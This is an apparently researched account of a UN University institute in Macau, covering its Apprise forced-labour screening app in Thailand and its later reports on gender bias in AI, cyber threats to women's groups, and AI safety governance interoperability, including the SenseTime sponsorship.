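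Few victims of forced labour or trafficking are officially identified. The institute's chapter on Thailand, GISWatch's *Apprise* (2019), compares an estimate of more than 24.9 million people in these conditions with the 85,613 victims identified worldwide in 2018, or about 0.3% of the estimate. The comparison is rough because it divides one year's identifications by everyone thought to be in such conditions, but even a large error would leave most victims unidentified. Huang (2019) explains in *Labor Exploitation* that exploitation is harder to recognise than robbery or theft, partly because it takes different forms in different industries.

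In an Apprise interview, a labour inspector, police officer or NGO staff member hands a phone to a worker, who listens to questions in their own language and answers yes or no. This lets the worker report abuse privately, and they can also signal that they want help. The app calculates a vulnerability rating from the answers and shows it to the phone's owner, who can use it to decide whether to investigate further. Every worker hears the same questions, so the result depends less on the interviewer's skill or prejudices.

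In *Apprise*, Hannah Thinyane and Bhat (2019) describe developing this design through five consultations in Thailand with more than 170 people. They followed Value Sensitive Design, a method in which designers ask what matters to everyone a system will affect, including people who will never use it. They wanted to support workers' "critical agency", roughly the ability to question their situation and act on it. Bhat had earlier worked on the study of WhatsApp in Ghana's election. Like the system in that study, this one collects reports from people in trouble and passes them to someone with more power.

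In March 2018 the team began a two-month pilot to check the questions, the translations and the calculation behind the rating. They met exploited migrants, NGOs and the Thai command centre that screens fishing boats, according to UNU Macau. Rogers (2018), in *Can a new app more safely identify human trafficking victims?*, reported from Bangkok that several groups in northern, central and southern Thailand were testing the app. UNU Macau's *Apprise Selected as Finalist in the World Justice Challenge* records that by 2019 the institute was also running a pilot in Vietnam, and that two global companies, VFC and Li & Fung, had announced they would use Apprise in supplier audits.

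Hannah Thinyane reported that the responders were keen on the rating and suggested using the answers to find hotspots of exploitation and decide where to run awareness campaigns. She later went further and told UNU that Apprise had "proven to tackle the existing issues" in fishing, manufacturing and sex work, but this is her own assessment as the app's designer. The responders' enthusiasm is good evidence that they found the app usable, but not that it identifies the right people. Testing that would require comparing the ratings with the results of full investigations, including investigations of workers the app had rated as safe.

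The GISWatch chapter's subtitle describes Apprise as AI. A longer UNU study, *Use of New Technologies for Consistent and Proactive Screening of Vulnerable Populations* (2021), calls it an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. Expert systems are AI in an older sense of the term. The hate-speech classifiers at Georgia Tech instead learned from labelled examples.

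However accurate the rating is, it is useful only if someone acts on it. In *Human Trafficking Screening in Humanitarian Relief and Development*, Hannah Thinyane calls identification a first step in helping workers leave. Workers who report abuse may need a safe place to live, permission to stay in the country, their unpaid wages and another job. Without these, they may have to return to the same employer after taking the risk of speaking up. When a company audit uncovers abuse, the buyer can protect its reputation by dropping the supplier, and the workers may lose their jobs as a result.

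### Political problems and technical tools

A common objection to projects like these is that they treat political problems as technical ones. Migrants are easy to exploit when they have few rights and little bargaining power, and women are offline partly because of poverty and other people's control over their lives. An app changes none of this, and it may make matters worse if a government can point to it instead of changing the law.

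The researchers accept much of the objection. The AI chapter in *Taking Stock* argues that technology alone cannot resolve an imbalance of power between women and men, and that individual women may use it to improve their lives without the system around them changing. Hannah Thinyane paired the claims for Apprise with a warning about its risks. In *Apprise*, Sassetti and Thinyane (2023) present their three years of work with the Thai government, NGOs and workers as an attempt to find out whether technology had any role in the first stage of labour inspections.

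Their more ambitious answer is that the tool can inform policy and inspections. If thousands of workers report the same abuse in the same industry, policymakers have evidence for new rules and inspectors know where to go. This is plausible, but the data come only from places where someone has chosen to screen workers. A map of hotspots would partly reflect where inspectors had already been, and boats and factories that nobody visits would appear free of abuse. The evidence also has to reach a government that wants to act on it, and Apprise depends on some of the same authorities for access to workers.

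## From digital development to AI governance, 2018–2026

The designers of Apprise hoped that workers' answers would eventually lead governments to write better rules. Under Jingbo Huang, who succeeded Best as director, the institute began to advise governments directly on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, institutions and practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence.

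Judging by its publications, the institute turned to AI governance in 2022, about four years after Best left. AI had come up before, in the 2019 chapter on gender bias and in the description of Apprise as AI. But the institute seems to have carried out its first large study of AI policy between March and September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so the institute had started before the surge of public interest in AI.

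### Gender in South-East Asia's AI policies

The study became *Gender-sensitive AI Policy in Southeast Asia* (2023), by Fournier-Tombs, Lee and colleagues. They wrote it for ITU's regional office, and Australia's foreign ministry funded it. Research teams in Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines catalogued uses of AI, reviewed national policies and interviewed 23 people from government, business, universities and civil society for 45 to 60 minutes each. Local researchers summarised and coded the interviews, and the lead researcher combined the results. ITU also held workshops where officials and others could comment on the work in progress.

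The 23 interviews were spread across four sectors in four countries, which is fewer than two per sector in each country on average, and the Philippines had fewer interviews than the other countries. They can show what some well-informed people thought, but they are a weak basis for judging how aware policymakers were of the risks, which was one of the research questions.

Fournier-Tombs and colleagues derived three kinds of risk from the UN convention on discrimination against women, which all four countries have joined. Discrimination means that someone gets a worse result because of the group they belong to, as when hiring software at Amazon counted attendance at a women's college against applicants. Stereotyping is easiest to see in translation. Spoken Chinese does not distinguish "he" from "she", so translation software has to choose. In a test of ten short sentences in March 2021, Google's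 translator used "he" for the programmer, the philosopher and the captain, and "she" for the people who did the laundry, looked after the child, danced and worked as secretaries. Microsoft's translator used "he" in every sentence it managed to translate. Exclusion means that women have little part in making or governing AI, or in its benefits. There is typically one woman for every three men among AI programmers.

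Some of the evidence for discrimination is weaker than it looks. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues write that the Apple Card, an American credit card, gave men far better terms than otherwise identical women, but New York's financial regulator had already investigated and reported in March 2021 that it found no unlawful discrimination. They also write that facial recognition was up to 35% more likely to misidentify women, particularly women of colour. The underlying study, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found an error rate of nearly 35% when one program guessed the sex of darker-skinned women. That is a serious failure, but guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them.

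The main finding about policy is firmer, because anyone can check it against the national strategies. All four countries' strategies mention ethics or fairness, but they treat gender only in passing and seldom name the groups most at risk. Recent AI projects in the region had not included assessments of their effects on women or other groups. The eight case studies cover uses of AI that could help women as well as harm them, including breast cancer detection software in Malaysia, chatbots for survivors of violence in Thailand, and driver verification in Indonesian ride-hailing apps.

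Fournier-Tombs and colleagues proposed that each country assign a committee or institution to assess high-risk uses of AI. They also recommended gender guidelines for companies and public bodies, shared regional technical standards, and investment in women's AI training, networks and companies. As with Best and Modi's count of women in AI, the case for hiring more women rests partly on the expectation that they would build fairer systems, which the study did not test.

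### AI, peace and security

The institute then applied this approach to the Women, Peace and Security agenda, the UN policy programme on protecting women in conflict and including them in peacemaking. The Security Council began this agenda with Resolution 1325 in 2000. UN Women had taken up the subject before the institute did, publishing a brief in April 2022 on AI's promise and dangers for women peacebuilders in Asia and the Pacific, *From Warfare to Peace building* (Håkansson Schmidt, 2022).

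UN Women and the institute launched their joint report, *Artificial Intelligence and the Women, Peace and Security Agenda in South-East Asia*, in Bangkok on 21 May 2024, after 12 months of research. Australia and South Korea paid for it. The report is only partly a product of the Macau institute, because Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who had led the earlier study in Macau, led this one from UNU's Centre for Policy Research.

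The report keeps discrimination, stereotyping and exclusion and adds a fourth kind of gender bias, insecurity, for cases in which AI puts women's safety at risk. Fabricated sexual images of an activist, made to drive her out of public life, would be an example. As Stuart and Fournier-Tombs (2024) explain in *New UN Research Reveals Impact of AI and Cybersecurity*, the report also sorts AI by its purpose:

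- AI for peace includes tools that help to prevent conflict or track evidence of human rights abuses.
- Neutral AI presumably covers general-purpose systems, such as those behind social media and chatbots.
- AI for conflict covers military uses.

Aggie would belong under AI for peace, but it shows the limits of sorting tools by purpose. Software that gathers posts about violence and passes them to the police could also help a government find its critics. How it is used depends largely on who runs it and who receives the reports.

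Stuart and Fournier-Tombs conclude that women are less likely than men to benefit from AI for peace, because women use it less and the systems are biased against them. This is plausible given the gaps in phone ownership and internet use that Sey and Hafkin documented. To confirm it, researchers would have to compare how women and men benefit from the same tool.

The recommendations are that governments and companies should reduce the harm existing systems do, especially on social media but also through chatbots and mobile apps, and should support new AI tools for peacebuilding that takes account of women's needs. The institute had once built such tools itself, though not specifically for women.

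### Cyber threats to women's organisations

A companion report covered cybersecurity among civil society groups and women human rights defenders, a UN term for women and girls who work on any human rights issue and for people of any gender who work on women's rights. The institute was already working on it by July 2023 and planned to use surveys and interviews, according to UNU's *Cyber Resilience among Women CSOs and Women Human Right Defenders* (2023). Mamello Thinyane's earlier project in Macau had also tried to help civil society withstand cyberattacks, and the new study added a focus on gender.

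The researchers compared women's organisations with civil society groups that do not work on gender or women's rights. The women's organisations expected and experienced more threats. Stuart and Fournier-Tombs report that the differences were largest for online harassment, trolling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details without permission). A later UNU research brief adds impersonation to the list. Most of the groups knew about the risks, but many could not prepare for an attack or recover from one.

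These attacks target people more than computers, so better passwords would do little against most of them. That supports the researchers' decision to study human behaviour rather than technical skill. The reason women's organisations suffer more is less certain. Stuart and Fournier-Tombs attribute the difference to the organisations' work on gender, and the sexualised content of the abuse is good evidence for that. But women's groups may also be more visible online or quicker to recognise and report harassment, and comparing survey answers cannot easily separate these explanations.

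Jaimee Stuart, a senior researcher in Macau, turned the two reports into manuals for people who run training courses. UN Women's cybersecurity manual, *Facilitators' Manual* (2024), came out that July for use with self-directed online courses. Its aims include helping women's advocates reduce their risks and setting up groups where they can keep learning from each other. The plan was to begin in Thailand and Vietnam, with materials in English, Thai and Vietnamese.

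UNU's *New UN Training Manuals to Build Capacity in AI and Cybersecurity* lists what participants should learn but gives no results. A test with a control group, like the one Best's team ran in Liberia, could show whether participants learned anything, but it would take longer to find out whether they suffered less from attacks.

### Making AI rules compatible

The next large report moved from gender and conflict to AI safety. *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of China, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom for autonomous vehicles, education and cross-border data. The text is dated October 2025.

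Suppose a self-driving car films its surroundings in one country and the manufacturer stores the footage in another. The two countries may disagree about whether the people in the footage have a right to privacy, who is liable after a crash, and what format the data should have. Interoperability means the countries can deal with such differences without adopting identical rules. Chin and colleagues define it as the methods that let jurisdictions understand, interpret and apply AI safety rules together across borders, and they divide it into three parts.

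Ethical interoperability is the ability to cooperate despite different moral frameworks. A shared vocabulary can help, such as the six principles that NATO members have agreed on for their use of AI. But "privacy" can mean different things in different legal systems, even when everyone signs the same text. Chin and colleagues therefore also suggest that developers disclose how they designed a system and how people use it, so that each institution can judge it by its own principles. Countries would then only have to agree on what developers must disclose, which should be easier than agreeing on values.

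Legal interoperability is the coordination of regulations. Chin and colleagues call it a "third way" between fragmentation and harmonisation, but they also list harmonisation among its main mechanisms, so it is unclear how similar they want the laws to be. Technical interoperability comes from compatible standards, such as open standards and common protocols. Standards can matter as much as laws, because a government can make a voluntary standard compulsory by citing it in legislation.

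The researchers compared each country's regulatory objectives, regulators, ethical principles, binding measures, sector-specific frameworks, technical standards and main risks. They made 20 recommendations, including a multilateral system for coordinating AI and data rules, a global AI safety benchmark, more consistent liability rules for autonomous vehicles and planning for catastrophic risks. As one would expect from a UN institute, they also want the UN to be the main forum for discussing AI ethics.

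Chin and colleagues conclude that governance is moving towards a model based on evidence and outcomes, which complements frameworks built on general principles, and that this shift reflects a growing international consensus. Four countries are a narrow basis for that conclusion. The comparison crosses an important political divide, since South Korea, Singapore and the UK signed the Seoul Declaration on AI in May 2024 and China did not. But it leaves out the European Union and the United States, whose rules many AI companies also have to follow. It also includes no poor or conflict-affected country, although they name the Global South's limited participation as an obstacle to interoperability.

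### SenseTime's sponsorship

SenseTime, a Chinese AI company best known for facial recognition, paid for the interoperability study. Chin and colleagues thank the company in their acknowledgements but do not say how much it paid or whether it had any part in choosing the subject or reviewing drafts. The United States put SenseTime on a trade blacklist in 2019, accusing it of involvement in the surveillance of Uyghurs in China. The company has rejected the accusation.

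Funders had a stake in some of the earlier research too. The MacArthur Foundation paid for Aggie and later told the story of the rescue in Zaria. SenseTime differs because it has to obey the kind of rules the institute was advising on. It has worked in two of the three sectors in the comparison, developing driver-assistance software and AI teaching materials for schools. Any company that sells AI in several countries also saves money if those countries' rules are compatible. One recommendation is to promote ethical self-certification, which is usually easier for companies than outside inspection. Facial recognition is not one of the three cases, although Fournier-Tombs and colleagues had listed biometric identification among the high-risk uses of AI.

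None of this shows that SenseTime influenced the findings. Other recommendations, such as more transparency and accountability and extra protection for data that crosses borders, would probably mean more work for AI companies. The study's seven authors came from six institutions, disclosed the funding and named several people who commented on the work. UNU's charter also protects its academic freedom.

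These safeguards are useful, but they don't explain why the subject was chosen, and that choice is where a sponsor can have the most influence without changing the text. The mix of institutions also has limits, because the research lead for China works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the country's industry ministry. A published agreement that barred the sponsor from choosing cases or approving the text would answer more of the doubts.

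### Networks, conferences and partnerships

A growing share of the institute's AI work is bringing people together. In 2024, UNU launched the UNU Global AI Network for universities, companies, governments, international organisations and civil society groups. The network is meant to help carry out the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted that year, and to bring more participants from the Global South into discussions of AI. In *Advancing Safe, Interoperable and Human-Centered AI Governance*, UNU presents the interoperability study as an example of what the network can do.

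Members pledge to follow UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, but UNU describes no procedure for checking that they do. Those joining from 2026 pay a fee that depends on their tier, and members can also buy sponsorship packages. This gives UNU some income it needs, since voluntary contributions to its institutes had fallen sharply by 2017. It also lets AI companies join and sponsor a network that promotes research on how to govern them.

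The institute has also held yearly AI conferences, the latest in November 2026. It added a hub at Tsinghua University in Beijing in April 2026 and a partnership with Tencent, the Chinese internet company that owns WeChat, in July. KITA AI, by contrast, is an AI tool for people to use.

Conferences, webinars and partnerships may spread research or lead to more of it, but they are not findings. The researchers presented their work at a webinar on interoperability that the Internet Society's UK chapter held in November 2025, according to the Internet Society's *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance Ethics, Regulations, and Standards*. This does not show that a regulator used the work.

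Evidence that policy changed is harder to find. The governments of Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines contributed to the 2023 study, so officials probably knew of its proposals. A year later the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to which all four belong, published a regional guide to AI governance and ethics. The guide fits the study's call for shared standards, but many others were asking for the same thing, so the timing alone is weak evidence of the study's influence. No government appears to have publicly credited one of the institute's AI reports with a change in its laws or standards.

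### How much of the earlier research continues

| | 2015–2021 | 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subjects | Election monitoring, women's digital access, citizens' data, forced labour | Gender bias in AI, cyber threats to women's groups, AI safety rules |
| Researchers | Moreno, Sey, Hannah Thinyane, Mamello Thinyane | Fournier-Tombs, Stuart, Stinckwich, Chin |
| Methods | Building and piloting software, compiling statistics, consultations | Interviews, surveys, comparing policies, writing training materials |
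| Project funders | Humanity United, the Freedom Fund | Australia, South Korea, SenseTime |

Gender is the clearest link between the institute's earlier work on digital development and its work on AI. The 2023 study drew on a UNESCO report about the female voices of digital assistants. That report came out of EQUALS, the partnership whose research group Sey had led from Macau. The 2024 reports also bring together peace and gender, which Best's 2015 plan had assigned to separate laboratories. Exclusion remains a concern, but for Sey and Hafkin it mostly meant women who had no phone or could not get online, while the AI reports deal more often with who designs and governs the systems, which may harm women who are already online.

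None of the four earlier researchers in the table was on the team for either the 2023 study or the interoperability report. Huang and Serge Stinckwich, the head of research, advised on the study and helped to lead the report, so the newer reports share managers with the older work more than they share authors. The AI programme therefore probably grew much more from the institute's subjects and its partnerships with other UN bodies than from its earlier technical projects.

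The biggest change is in method, from building and testing systems to recommending policy. In Ghana, Moreno and colleagues could discover the flaws in Aggie's handling of WhatsApp only by building the system and watching people use it. A recommendation to set up a committee or align two standards can fail just as badly, but nobody will know until a government tries it and someone studies the result. The technical work that followed most directly from Aggie, the hate speech classifiers, came from Best's laboratory at Georgia Tech, not Macau.
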